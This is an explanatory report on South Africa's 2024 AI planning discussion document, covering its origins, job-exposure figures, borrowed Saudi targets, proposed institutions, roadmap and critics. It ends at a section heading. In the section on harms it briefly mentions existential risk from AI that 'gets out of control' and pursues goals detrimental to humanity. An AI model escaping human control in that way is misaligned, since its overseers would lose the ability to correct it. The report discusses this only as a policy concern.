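# South Africa's April 2024 Discussion Document on AI Planning

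## Where the discussion document came from and what status it had

South Africa's National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Planning Discussion Document is a 53-page draft on how the country should develop, use and regulate AI. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) presented it on 5 April 2024 at a government summit in Johannesburg. The document had no legal force, and Cabinet had not approved it. The DCDT wanted comments on it as a step towards a national policy. In August 2024 the department followed it with a much shorter policy framework. As of December 2026, South Africa still has not adopted a national AI policy.

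The document has circulated under several names. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for Ethical Artificial Intelligence in South Africa* (Fokane, 2024) cites it by the title above, and the law firm Werksmans used nearly the same words in *The AI National Policy* (2024). Journalists and industry bodies mostly wrote "draft National AI Plan" or "draft AI strategy". The DCDT had launched a consultation, but *Artificial Intelligence South Africa* (2024), a notice for American exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, described the "launch of the National AI Plan" and stated lower down that the plan was still under consideration.

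### The presidential commission and the AI institute

The DCDT took its mandate for the document from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR). "Fourth industrial revolution" is the South African government's usual term for the changes that AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected machines bring to production and social life. President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed the commission's members in 2019 and chaired it, with Professor Tshilidzi Marwala as his deputy. The commission was asked to propose a national strategy for these technologies and recommend which institutions should carry it out.

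The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution devoted little of its comparative work to AI planning. In its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners observed that many countries had written strategies since 2017, mostly about AI. For that reason they highlighted countries with a different emphasis, such as Germany and Malaysia for manufacturing and Singapore for digital government services. They criticized South Africa's own industrial plan, which they thought spread investment over many fields without a finite list of priorities.

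The commission handed its report to Ramaphosa in August 2020. Cabinet approved it on 23 September, according to *Communications and Digital Technologies Input*, a later submission to Parliament by the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT). Mzekandaba (2020), in *SA's 4IR roadmap gets Cabinet nod*, described the decision more narrowly, as approval to publish the report in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The DCDT then consulted stakeholders and drew up an implementation plan.

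The commission explicitly called for an AI institute, but it is less clear how far its report amounts to a mandate for a national AI plan. Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, then the communications minister, presented the report's eight priorities in October 2020, and the one on AI was to create an institute. According to SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020), she spoke of building AI capabilities that other African states could also use, and the priorities it reports do not include a national AI plan. TimesLIVE's *Mondli Gungubele addresses National Artificial Intelligence Summit* does trace the 2024 summit back to the commission, but on the basis of a more general recommendation in the report, which stressed a comprehensive approach to adopting AI.

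The Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA) also predates the discussion document. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the next minister, launched it on 30 November 2022 at the Johannesburg Business School, together with the head of the Tshwane University of Technology and Marwala, the commission's deputy chairperson, who was by then also vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg. The AIISA is a network of AI hubs based at universities and similar institutions, and each hub serves an economic sector.

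The South African Government's official notice, *Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni launches Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa* (2022), dates the opening of both universities' hubs to that same day. But the University of Johannesburg's *UJ and TUT collaborate to launch TUT Hub of the AI Institute* (2023) reports that the Tshwane hub had its own launch in Pretoria on 24 March 2023. So for more than a year before the discussion document appeared, South Africa had a national AI institute but no national AI strategy.

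### A gap in national strategy

Chiwewe and Marivate consider that gap the overriding challenge for AI in the country. They describe a good deal of activity without a common direction in *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, a case study of South African science policy. South Africa had been instrumental in the 2021 Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint, a guide to help African governments write AI policies and strategies, but had not yet written its own.

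Other public bodies besides the DCDT were already working on AI planning. The National Advisory Council on Innovation had started an initiative to develop recommendations for a national AI strategy, and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research organisation, was leading it. The Department of Science and Innovation's ten-year plan also called for an AI strategy and an ethics framework.

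Other African governments had acted sooner. In an interview for Mzekandaba's *South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits* (2024), Nathan-Ross Adams, an associate at the law firm Michalsons, named Kenya, Morocco, Egypt and Madagascar as countries with national AI strategies. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) gave Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as examples of African states with adopted national policies. Only Egypt is on both lists, so how far South Africa lagged depends on whether one counts strategies or adopted policies, and at what date.

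Adams thought the government could no longer ignore AI, because its silence risked making South Africa, one of the continent's economic hubs, look uninterested. Anish Kurien, acting director of the Tshwane hub, told Mzekandaba that the country was behind on AI policy but ahead in other areas. The consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked South Africa 68th of 181 countries for government AI readiness in 2022, when the country had no published AI strategy.

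### The text, its author and its date

The DCDT credits Alfred Mashishi, one of its chief directors (a senior civil service rank), with preparing the document. Johan Steyn, founder of the firm AIforBusiness.net, told Mzekandaba that academics had written it, and he attributed its occasionally academic tone to this. Academics may have contributed, but the credit to Mashishi makes the document a departmental product.

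A disclaimer states that the text is for discussion and that its borrowed quotations are not yet properly sourced. The first point is ordinary for a consultation paper, but the second is less so because the document relies on academic work and reports from global consultancies. Without proper sources, readers cannot always check a borrowed statement or tell whether the department has adopted it as its own view.

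The document is dated October 2023, six months before its release, but the department must have kept revising it until at least December 2023, because it cites figures updated that month. This is consistent with a November 2023 speech, *Artificial Intelligence Expo Africa 2023*, by Mondli Gungubele, who had succeeded Ntshavheni as minister. He told an industry audience that his department was "currently developing an AI National Plan" for both generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and applied AI in particular sectors.

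In the same speech, Gungubele said that a draft Data and Cloud Policy would soon go to Cabinet. The DCDT therefore had two related drafts in progress when the AI document came out.

### The summit of 5 April 2024

The National AI Government Summit, the first of its kind in South Africa, took place at the University of Johannesburg's AI hub in Auckland Park, Johannesburg. Gungubele argued for a plan mainly to coordinate existing work. He said that government, companies, universities and civil society had all started AI initiatives, and that the best approach was "to devise a plan that would encompass all". Engineering News reported that the aim was for the main players to agree on national priorities.

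He also made an economic argument, citing a study by the consultancy Access Partnership that put the benefits of AI at about $136 billion for South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya combined. For South Africa alone, Chiwewe and Marivate cite an Access Partnership estimate of up to $52.2 billion by 2030. Both figures are projections of what AI could bring if these countries adopt it, not of what a government plan would add.

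Gungubele also wanted South Africa to be among the early adopters so that it would remain a relevant trading partner, and he argued that policy had to adapt to protect human rights. Khumalo (2024), in *Gungubele*, quotes him as saying the day was for government and the sector "to initiate a policy regulatory framework". That was a modest aim, given that Cabinet had dealt with the commission's report three and a half years earlier.

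The minister's most concrete announcements were about the AI hubs, whose sectors he said were chosen for their weight in the economy. The Johannesburg hub works on manufacturing, which he put at close to 14% of gross domestic product, and the Tshwane hub works mainly on the automotive industry. A third hub, for agriculture, was about to open at the Central University of Technology in the Free State. A fourth, for defence, was to open before the end of May at the Military Academy in Saldanha, on the west coast. The government scheduled that launch for 3 May, according to the South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches fourth hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute*.

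Gungubele wanted at least 11 hubs in total. The fields he named for the rest included health, media and languages, the built environment and the "just energy transition", South Africa's term for a move away from coal that also protects workers and communities.

The DCDT proposed an AI Expert Advisory Council, a group of "eminent persons" who would guide the country on AI policy and regulation. The council did not yet exist, and in the interim Gungubele appointed Vukosi Marivate to lead a task force that would work with the department to recommend members. Marivate is a professor of computer science at the University of Pretoria, co-founded the AI company Lelapa AI, and co-wrote the case study on the missing national strategy. The task force's brief, as announced, was limited to finding council members, and the reports of the summit mention no role for it in rewriting the document.

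### The route from discussion document to policy

The organisers of AI Expo Africa, a trade show whose director chaired a panel at the summit, called the summit a "pre-policy process". According to AI Expo Africa's *National AI Summit to share the contents of draft National AI Plan* (2024), the department would first collect comments from stakeholders and work them into the draft. The revised plan would then go through Cabinet, which would release it for public comment. Engineering News reported that the provincial seminars would take place during that public comment period, to gather views from outside Johannesburg before the department settled the final text. In April 2024 the process was at the first step. Fin24's *It should be completely reworked* (2024) reported that the provisions were on their way to key stakeholders for feedback and had yet to go to Cabinet.

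Accounts differ on what the draft was meant to become. Engineering News referred to a National AI Policy. Fokane expected a final plan, and understood that the advisory council would help develop a separate strategy to inform it. Adams described the usual international order as a strategy first, then a policy, then regulation. These are different instruments, and anyone who wanted to comment had to guess which one was intended.

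The DCDT explained the general procedure four months later, in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024). It divides policy-making into four stages:

- formulation, in which officials define the problem and gather evidence from research, from practice and from citizens;
- adoption, in which the draft goes for approval to groups of ministers, to the forum of departmental heads (the Forum of South African Directors-General) and to Cabinet;
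- implementation, with a budget, staff, responsibilities and timelines;
- monitoring and evaluation.

Under this scheme, the discussion document is part of policy formulation, and implementation requires Cabinet's approval. The route announced at the summit sent the draft to Cabinet before the public had commented, so the final version would presumably have had to go back to Cabinet.

Even a policy that completes every stage is not a law. It sets out what the government intends to do and on what principles, while an Act is a binding law that Parliament passes, the president signs and the courts enforce. Bhagattjee and Stephens (2024) write in *An initial step to establish an AI policy and regulatory framework* that once the government has adopted a policy as a white paper, its formal statement of policy, the white paper usually informs later regulations or legislation. The DCDT's framework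 likewise treats the national AI policy as the basis for regulations and "potentially an AI Act". In April 2024, a binding AI law was therefore at least two stages away, because the government had to adopt a policy and Parliament then had to legislate.

Gazetting is the formal publication of a government text in the Government Gazette. It does not by itself make the text law, since the Gazette carries drafts, notices and reports as well as Acts. The commission's report appeared there on 23 October 2020 "for general information", which did not make its recommendations binding. Gazetting a draft policy usually opens the official period for comment.

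The DCDT never gazetted the discussion document for comment. Gungubele had announced the policy process less than eight weeks before the general election of 29 May 2024, and a new minister took over the department after the vote. The first AI policy text that the department gazetted for comment was the Draft National AI Policy of 10 April 2026, two years after the summit. Baker McKenzie (2026) advised its clients that this draft was a roadmap of principles and priorities "rather than binding rules at this stage".

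## What the document proposed

The discussion document has three parts. Part A reviews the global debate about AI, Part B describes South Africa's situation, and Part C sets out the plan, with national targets, new institutions, rules and dates.

### The global debate and South Africa's position

The DCDT's background material describes how other countries use and govern AI. Gungubele summarised the international debate in remarks reported by Engineering News. He said that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, sees AI as a tool that will do people good, that a UN task force on AI connects it with prosperity and human rights, and that others see it as a challenge to human ethical foundations. South Africa takes its view from the PC4IR, which in his words regards AI as "a technology tool that will advance our social and economic prosperity".

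The department assumed that the country should adopt AI, and asked mainly where and how. Gungubele wanted an AI hub for every priority sector on Werksmans's list that did not already have one. The plan also had to fit the National Development Plan, the government's long-term programme to 2030.

### The economic case and the 9.7 million jobs

The DCDT expected AI to advance economic growth, but it also expected AI to disrupt work, and it put a number on this. It applied an exposure rate of 40% to a labour force of 24,267,566 people:

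0.40 × 24,267,566 = 9,707,026

That gives about 9.7 million exposed jobs. The multiplication is correct, but "exposed" means only that AI can do, or help with, a good part of what the job requires. An exposed worker may lose the job, keep it and get more done, or see little change, so the figure is not a forecast of job losses.

The 40% matches a finding by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. The paper came out in October 2023, the month on the discussion document's cover. Using survey data from six countries, they found that nearly 40% of workers in South Africa, Brazil and Colombia were in occupations with high exposure to AI. The South African data came from a 2019 labour market survey.

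The analysis started with an existing index that scores each occupation by how far AI overlaps with the human abilities the occupation requires. The index links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and text creation, to 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Each ability counts for more if it is common and important in the occupation. An occupation has "high exposure" if its score is above the median for all occupations.

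This index cannot distinguish a job that AI would take over from one that it would support. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a measure of complementarity, which they call θ (theta), to estimate how likely it is that AI would assist the worker. It is the average of six components:

- communication, such as face-to-face contact and public speaking;
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health;
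- physical conditions, such as outdoor work;
- criticality, meaning how serious errors are and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions;
- how far the work is unstructured and not yet automated;
- the education and training that the job requires.

They then reduced each occupation's exposure in line with its θ:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, so their exposure stays the same. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, and the formula multiplies their exposure by 0.53. Lawyers and telemarketers are about equally exposed before the adjustment, but telemarketers rank much higher afterwards because software can easily take over tasks such as describing products and recording customers' details.

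About 40% of South African workers were in high-exposure jobs, and about half of those workers had low complementarity. This second group, roughly 20% of all workers, was the one the IMF economists considered most at risk of replacement. The 20% figure measures vulnerability and is not a prediction of job losses.

The DCDT also seems to have applied the percentage to the wrong population. Statistics South Africa counted 16.7 million employed and 7.8 million unemployed people in the third quarter of 2023. The total of 24.5 million is close to the department's figure, which suggests that the DCDT included unemployed people. The IMF study covered only employed people. Applying the same 40% to that group gives about 6.7 million exposed jobs, of which about 3.3 million have low complementarity.

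Those numbers correct the department's arithmetic, but they are not reliable estimates either. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the exposure index ranks occupations against one another and is not suited to counting the total number of exposed workers. They thought it unwise to attempt such a count while AI was changing so quickly.

The findings on who is exposed are more useful for policy. In South Africa, women are more exposed than men, partly because more of them do clerical work, which is highly exposed to AI but has little potential to be supported by it. Across the six countries, graduates are more exposed than people with little schooling, but they also tend to have jobs that AI could support. The benefits are concentrated among high earners, while the risk of replacement is spread fairly evenly across income levels.

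Fokane reports that the DCDT proposed a social support fund to cushion disruption to the workforce. The likely claimants are clerks and others whose tasks AI can take over, not workers whose tasks it would support, so a fund sized for 9.7 million people would be far too large.

The other half of exposed workers may benefit from AI, but the IMF economists note that this requires the skills to use it, and that their measure leaves out whether a country has the necessary infrastructure. The International Labour Organization's working paper *Disruption without Dividend* (2026) supports the general picture for generative AI. Judging by their mix of occupations, developing economies face less automation than rich ones but have comparable potential for AI to assist workers. On this evidence, the case for a South African plan depends at least as much on training and connectivity as on protection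 from job losses.

### National targets and costs

The plan has numerical targets for skills, business and research standing:

- 30% of workers trained in basic AI and data skills;
- 20,000 AI specialists;
- 5,000 AI experts;
- 100 to 300 AI start-ups;
- "70 Bn" of investment, with no currency given;
- places in the top 20 of world rankings.

The training target is the most ambitious in the number of people it covers. Thirty per cent of the 16.7 million people employed is about five million, or about 7.3 million if the DCDT meant the whole labour force, as in its jobs calculation. The start-up target is loose by comparison, since the lower end of its range is a third of the upper end.

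The list closely follows one in the Saudi Data & AI Authority's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020). Its targets for 2030 included basic training for 40% of the workforce, 15,000 specialists, 5,000 experts and 300 start-ups. The strategy defines specialists as graduates in the field who can support its development, and experts as specialists who work on innovation.

The "70 Bn" target doesn't specify a currency, and its resemblance to the Saudi target makes the intended amount less certain. The US International Trade Administration read it as 70 billion rand, or $3.7 billion, to come from government, local and foreign investors by 2030. SDAIA's target was 75 billion riyals, with 30 billion from abroad and 45 billion from within the country. If the DCDT adapted the Saudi figure without converting it, the target would be 70 billion riyals, or about $18.7 billion, five times as much. The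 rand is more plausible because this is a South African government document, but an investor could not confirm that from the target alone.

The DCDT also estimated that 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, would cost at least R70 billion, and that AI systems and cybersecurity would cost over R100 billion. The total of more than R170 billion is over twice the investment target, if that target is in rand. The estimates could still fit the target if it covers only investment in AI proper and the money for networks comes from elsewhere.

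### Who would run the plan

Cabinet is at the top of the proposed structure. Below it, the communications minister would be in charge, advised by the AI Expert Advisory Council. The AIISA would come next, with the AI hubs and three offices under it.

The council would give the general guidance Gungubele had announced and also work with the DCDT on the strategy that the national AI policy was to contain. The minister would appoint its members, so it could advise him but not overrule him.

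The AIISA would have a larger role than it had as a university network. According to Werksmans, the DCDT wanted it to guide the department in developing and carrying out the policy and any AI-specific regulation. This overlaps considerably with the council's job. Both were to have a say on regulation, even if the council otherwise advised on direction and the AIISA handled execution. The AIISA would also help write rules for a technology that its own hubs exist to promote.

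The hubs would involve companies, investors and civil society as well as universities. Eleven is a large number of hubs, given the PC4IR's complaint about scattered investment.

The three offices would divide the work by technology:

- an AI management office, for the AI programme itself;
- a data and cloud office, for the data and remote computing capacity on which AI systems run;
- an office for the internet of things and e-government, covering networks of connected devices and sensors as well as online public services.

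The data and cloud office would work in a field where the government's policy was still a draft. All the bodies in the structure answer to the minister or advise him, so none of them is an independent regulator.

### AI inside government

The DCDT wanted the state to use AI as well as promote it. Its plans included AI in e-government services and better data architecture, the way an organisation stores, structures and connects its data. The department proposed to upgrade and maintain public data systems in key sectors. This work has to come early because a system that helps officials process applications, for example, needs digital records that are consistent and accessible across offices.

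Engineering News lists two further projects, an AI Maturity Assessment Framework for South Africa and a "data collaborative space" in Africa. Maturity frameworks usually grade how ready organisations are to use AI, based on factors such as data, skills and internal rules. A government could use the grades to decide which departments should begin with AI and which need basic digital work first. The data space would extend data sharing beyond South Africa's borders, and it would need common rules on privacy and access because national data protection laws differ.

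The DCDT also wanted the government to invest in locally developed AI and support technology start-ups. The state can help such companies by buying from them, but only if departments know what they need and can provide usable data.

### Harms and ethical principles

The discussion document covers harms that AI already causes and harms it might cause later. The current harms are disinformation and fake news, bias and discrimination, abuse of copyright, and violations of privacy and data protection. Fokane thought this part needed more detail.

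For the possible future harms, the DCDT acknowledged that the best form of regulation was less clear. It listed five:

- anti-competitive behaviour, if a few companies control the most important AI models;
- risks from robots and autonomous devices, such as self-driving cars, that use AI to choose their actions;
- social risks from heavy job losses;
- criminal behaviour or other highly dangerous outcomes;
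- existential risks, if AI were to "get out of control" and pursue goals detrimental to humanity.

The discussion document lists existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, alongside much more ordinary problems of competition and employment. The inclusion of existential risk shows that the DCDT had noticed the international debate on loss of control over AI. But these problems need different remedies, because a competition authority can investigate a dominant company after complaints, whereas an AI system that escapes human control might leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

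Werksmans links the danger of crime and other serious outcomes to military AI used without appropriate controls. Defence was also one of the plan's priority sectors and was about to get its own hub. Developing military AI is compatible with wanting to control it, but the defence hub would need rules sooner than most other hubs.

The discussion document proposed six principles for the ethical use of AI: accountability, inclusivity, safety and reliability, fairness, transparency, and privacy and security. Lists like this are common in AI policy, and most of the difficulty is in applying them. Transparency might require a bank to tell customers that software assessed their loan application, or to explain the decision. Fairness could mean equal error rates for different groups or equal access to the service, and a system may meet one standard but not the other. Someone has to choose between such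 readings before a company or court can apply the principles.

### Regulation without a chosen model

The DCDT called for separate AI legislation and planned more specific regulations on AI applications, data computing, AI industries, copyright and patents, the protection of intellectual property, unfair competition, and AI standards. At the same time, it wanted a framework of ethics and human rights that would "enable even some degree of self-regulation", in which companies follow their own rules or an industry code.

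These approaches can be combined. Parliament could pass a short Act with general duties, ministers could fill in the details by regulation, and industry codes could cover low-risk uses. But the DCDT did not choose this or any other combination, and Werksmans concluded that the document does not settle the approach to regulation. One passage suggests that whoever writes the rules "should consider disclosure requirements around the use of AI techniques", but it does not specify who would have to disclose what, or to whom.

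The DCDT thought South Africa could learn from the European Union's AI Act and other legal systems, but that its own rules should suit local conditions and the capacity of its infrastructure. The European Parliament had approved the Act in March 2024, a few weeks before the summit. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. One practical reason for this caution is that a risk-based law needs staff who can check whether companies have classified and tested their systems properly. The DCDT did not specify which parts of the European model it wanted to adopt.

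The choice of legal instrument also affects the timetable. A South African minister can make binding regulations only under an Act that grants that power. The country already has laws on copyright, patents, competition and data protection, but other departments administer them. For much of its list, the DCDT would therefore have needed a new Act or the cooperation of other ministers.

The Information Regulator, which enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, was already studying how AI affects privacy and had set up an AI reference group in its office, according to media reports that Fokane cites. Under that Act, it could deal with an AI system that misuses personal data without waiting for the national plan, but not with most of the other harms on the DCDT's list.

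### The roadmap

The DCDT attached dates to its main proposals:

| Year | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Expert Advisory Council |
| 2025 | 11 AI hubs; ethics and governance rules; AI standards |
| 2026 | Regulation of AI applications |
| 2027 | Central computing power |
| 2028 | Large language model centre |

The document schedules more for 2025 than for any other year. Fokane notes that regulations on competition, data and intellectual property were also due then, and sees the wait until 2025 as a possible concern. But 2025 was early for a country that still had to adopt a policy and pass a law. The schedule for the hubs was also tight. Four were open or about to open at the time of the summit, and the DCDT would have had to add another seven in roughly a year and a half.

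A large language model learns to produce text by processing very large amounts of it, which takes a great deal of computing power. The DCDT therefore scheduled shared computing capacity a year before the centre for such models. Both come after the regulation of AI applications, so the government would have set its rules for AI before it had the capacity to build large models of its own.

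## Whether it was fit for public consultation

Within three weeks of the summit, specialists disagreed over whether the document was worth commenting on. Lucien Pierce, a partner at the law firm Phukubje Pierce Masithela Attorneys, wanted the DCDT to rework it completely first. Nathan-Ross Adams, Johan Steyn and Anish Kurien thought it was a usable start. Adams and Steyn accepted several of Pierce's criticisms, so the dispute was mostly about what to do with a weak draft.

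Few people took part in this debate. Fokane, who wrote for the civil society organisation CIPESA, quotes an unnamed commentator who called the draft "a good start". The commentator is Steyn, and the quote comes from Mzekandaba's article. Fokane's summary of the critics repeats press coverage of the law firm Werksmans. Much of the April coverage draws on the same six people, four of them at law firms. Steyn wanted teachers and community leaders involved, but none of these reports quotes any.

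### The case for withdrawing it

Pierce published his objections on LinkedIn, and BusinessTech's *South Africa's proposed AI plan needs a rework* (2024) gives the fullest account of them. He found the document too long, full of jargon and errors, and unfinished in places. He also considered the timelines for regulation and infrastructure unrealistic, did not understand what "Centralised Computing Power" meant, and found no explanation of how South Africa would obtain the computing power it needed.

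The best argument for his position is that people can only comment usefully if they know what the government proposes. Because the draft discusses both binding law and self-regulation, a bank has to respond to both, and the department can later claim support for either. A large company can pay lawyers to work through all 53 pages, but a small business or a rural school cannot, so a confused draft also affects who responds.

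Werksmans lawyers Preeta Bhagattjee and Savanna Stephens also found the text repetitive and some of its provisions in conflict, and described much of it as a list of options and information from other sources. Even so, they welcomed it as a positive first step and hoped for a reworked version with contributions from companies, public bodies and the AI Expert Advisory Council. The council did not exist yet, so if the DCDT had withdrawn the draft at once, the officials who wrote it would have had to revise it without the council.

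### The case for keeping it in circulation

Adams called the document "okay as a start but it's just a start". He thought its commercial side was strong but that it had too little on ordinary South Africans and small businesses. He also thought its material from global consultancies did not fit local conditions. He still preferred a flawed statement to none because it showed other countries that South Africa took AI seriously.

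The signal reached at least one foreign government. The International Trade Administration told American exporters that the plan aimed to provide "a clear, step-by-step roadmap". This supports Adams's argument, but it also shows that when a government publishes early, readers abroad may mistake a rough draft for a settled plan.

Steyn at first called the document impressive and well thought through. His biggest concern was the school system, and he also did not want another two or three years to pass before anything significant happened. Ten days later, in *SA's AI plan presents both opportunities and hurdles*, Steyn (2024) reported industry experts' concerns that the document was vague and wrote that its approach to governance needed much improvement. He wanted business leaders to help write the next version and to concentrate on practical uses in agriculture, healthcare and finance.

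Kurien saw the summit as a way to formalise South Africa's work on AI policy, and he expected parts of the document to end up in the regulatory framework. As acting director of the Tshwane hub, he also had a stake in a plan that gave the hubs a central role.

Fokane gives a more immediate reason for urgency, the general election of 29 May 2024. A member of Parliament had already asked about AI-generated disinformation. The Independent Electoral Commission was working with technology companies and took complaints through Real411, a platform for reporting disinformation. The Information Regulator issued guidance covering the use of a person's voice or image in fake messages without consent. These examples show why rules on AI were needed, but also that existing bodies could act without a national plan. A few more months of drafting would have made little difference to the election, since no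 policy could have been in force by then.

The two sides were also closer on procedure than the headlines suggest. The DCDT planned to hear from stakeholders, revise the draft, and ask the wider public for comments only after Cabinet had seen it. Mining Weekly's *DCDT to establish artificial intelligence advisory panel* describes the summit as the start of this process. Pierce was in effect asking the department to revise the draft without the first round of comments. Whether he was right depends on which of the draft's faults comments could fix.

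### Responsibility for delivery

Pierce wrote that the document "fails to allocate responsibility", and Fin24 reported the same criticism from experts. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the DCDT did give roles to the minister, the advisory council, the AIISA and three new offices. But the criticism is correct for individual roadmap items, since the roadmap names neither an owner nor a budget for each one.

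The roadmap schedules centralised computing power for 2027 but leaves open who would run it. The proposed data and cloud office might, or the AIISA might. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research already manages a national Centre for High Performance Computing, which comes under a different minister. The roadmap also leaves open who would buy the machines, pay for the electricity and decide which researchers could use them. "Centralised" could mean one new data centre, a government contract with a cloud company or a network of existing university computers.

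The skills targets have the same problem. The DCDT does not run schools or universities, so it could not meet its targets for specialists and experts on its own. Steyn defended the document, but his comments on education strengthened Pierce's case. He thought the plan would "fall flat" without more on schooling, because schools were not producing enough learners ready for work or suitable further study. He wanted the education minister and the universities to be involved.

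A discussion draft can reasonably leave open who will do the work and who will fund it, provided that it identifies these questions and sets out the choices. Members of the public can then comment on which body is best placed to do the work. But they cannot commit another minister's budget or accept a task on that minister's behalf, so the DCDT had to settle these questions directly with other departments.

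### The missing Data and Cloud Policy

Pierce and Adams noticed that the document does not mention the draft Data and Cloud Policy. Steyn warned that the lack of a connection between the two could stifle the plan's implementation. In August 2024, lawyers from the firm Bowmans wrote in TechCentral that this had been a key criticism of the document.

The omission matters because developers need data to train and test most AI systems, and computers to process it. The draft Data and Cloud Policy covered the control and storage of data generated in South Africa, as well as shared computing capacity for the state.

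Suppose one of the AI hubs wants to train a system to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays from public hospitals. It has to know whether the hospitals may share the images, on what conditions, and whether the images may leave the country. If they may leave, the hub can rent computing power from a foreign cloud company. Otherwise it needs enough capacity within South Africa, which the DCDT did not plan to provide centrally until 2027. A rule on data storage can therefore determine whether an AI project is possible, what it costs and when it can start.

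Pierce saw hints in the discussion document of data sovereignty, the principle that a country should control the data generated within its borders. Such hints don't much help a company decide where to store its data. Strict local storage could give the state more control and create business for local data centres, but it could also make AI more expensive for start-ups that depend on foreign providers. The document needed to state a position on this trade-off or refer readers to the policy that would.

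The DCDT was drafting both texts and had proposed a data and cloud office in the AI plan, so its officials must have known about the other policy. The most likely explanation is poor coordination within the department, although it might have been reluctant to rely on a policy that was not final.

Consultation is good at finding gaps like this, and Pierce had pointed this one out by 16 April. Adding a reference would have been easy, but making the two policies agree on storage, access and computing power would have taken longer. The wider weakness persisted in the August 2024 framework, which Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) criticised in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* for its poor integration with existing policy.

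### Errors and repetition

The complaints about careless drafting are easy to verify. The DCDT printed its four priorities twice, once for "digitisation" and once with "AI" in its place. A clinic that moves its paper files to a computer has digitised them but has not adopted AI. Priorities for digitisation may also suit AI, but the department would have to explain why. The substitution suggests that it adapted an existing list instead of working out what AI required.

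Elsewhere the document refers to "8 key dimensions" but lists seven. Readers cannot tell whether the number is wrong or a dimension was left out, and if one was left out, they cannot comment on it.

The document also gives the output of the United States as "$26, 945 trillion". This is roughly right for 2023 if the comma marks the decimal, as is official usage in South Africa, but about a thousand times too high if it separates thousands. The stray space makes it harder to tell which the department meant, but this is probably a typing error and no policy depends on it.

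A proofreader could have found most of these mistakes in the six months between the date on the cover and the summit, so the fact that drafts exist to be corrected only partly excuses publishing them. The mistakes also take up attention that reviewers could have given to the regulation of AI or the department's doubtful jobs figure.

### Borrowed material

Besides setting similar numerical targets to Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy, the DCDT reused SDAIA's six dimensions, material from its table of initiatives and its descriptions of five priority sectors. Both texts contain the same sentence about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence", and both misspell his name as "McCarty". The shared misspelling leaves little doubt that the DCDT copied the text, though the two departments could have arrived at similar targets independently.

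Some of the copied material fits South Africa badly. The discussion document refers to "giga-projects", the Saudi term for very large state-backed developments. SDAIA wanted to test AI in these projects and in new cities such as NEOM, and presented them as a unique advantage of the kingdom. SDAIA chose its five sectors (education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility) partly from Saudi economic and budget reports. They do not include manufacturing or agriculture, although the DCDT had assigned hubs to both.

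The Saudi origin may also explain why South Africa's target of 20,000 specialists is higher than the 15,000 in the written Saudi strategy. The National's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* reported a public target of up to 20,000 specialists, which equals SDAIA's 15,000 specialists plus its 5,000 experts. If the DCDT took that total and added 5,000 experts of its own, it counted the experts twice. But the department may simply have chosen a higher number.

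A foreign target can be a sensible starting point, but it needs adjusting. South Africa has nearly twice as many people as Saudi Arabia, so the same 5,000 experts would be only about half as many per head. That might be realistic for a country with less public money to spend on AI, but the DCDT would have to make that argument. Adams's complaint about material that did not suit South Africa's reality applies especially to this target.

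The vague line on disclosure requirements, which Werksmans had cited as an example of the document's lack of direction, comes almost word for word from a second source. That source is *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Big Data in Finance*, a 2021 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The DCDT took much of the surrounding section from the same report and removed the word "financial".

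The original recommendation is much clearer. It concerns AI "in the provision of financial services", and the OECD explains that customers should know when a firm uses AI to deliver a product and when they are dealing with a machine instead of a person. They should also know what the system can and cannot do, so that they can choose between competing products. The DCDT cut the reference to finance, so its version no longer makes clear who should disclose what, and to whom.

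The OECD was also writing for many governments, so it could only suggest what policymakers should consider. As the policymaker, the DCDT could have recommended disclosure for banks alone or for every company that uses AI, or asked the public to choose between the two, but it repeated the OECD's advice instead.

The department's disclaimer about unsourced quotations makes this borrowing less deceptive but does not cover all of it, because a reader would not take a national target or a list of priority sectors for a quotation. The disclaimer also does not identify the works involved. The discussion document used real sources without crediting them, which is a different fault from that of the 2026 draft policy, which cited works that do not exist.

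Consultation is also a poor way to correct this fault. A training college could say whether it had enough teachers and places to help meet the target of 20,000 specialists, but it could not check a South African calculation that the DCDT had not published. On this point Pierce proposed a better remedy, which was for the department to name its sources and justify the borrowed figures before asking for comment.

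## How much of it reached the August 2024 framework

Little of the discussion document's specific content reached the National AI Policy Framework that the DCDT circulated four months later. Both texts cover skills, infrastructure, research, government use of AI and ethics, but the framework has none of the discussion document's targets, dates or new institutions. It also doesn't mention the document in its text or reference list. Published accounts differ on whether the DCDT was continuing the work it had presented at the summit or starting again.

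### Continuation or fresh start

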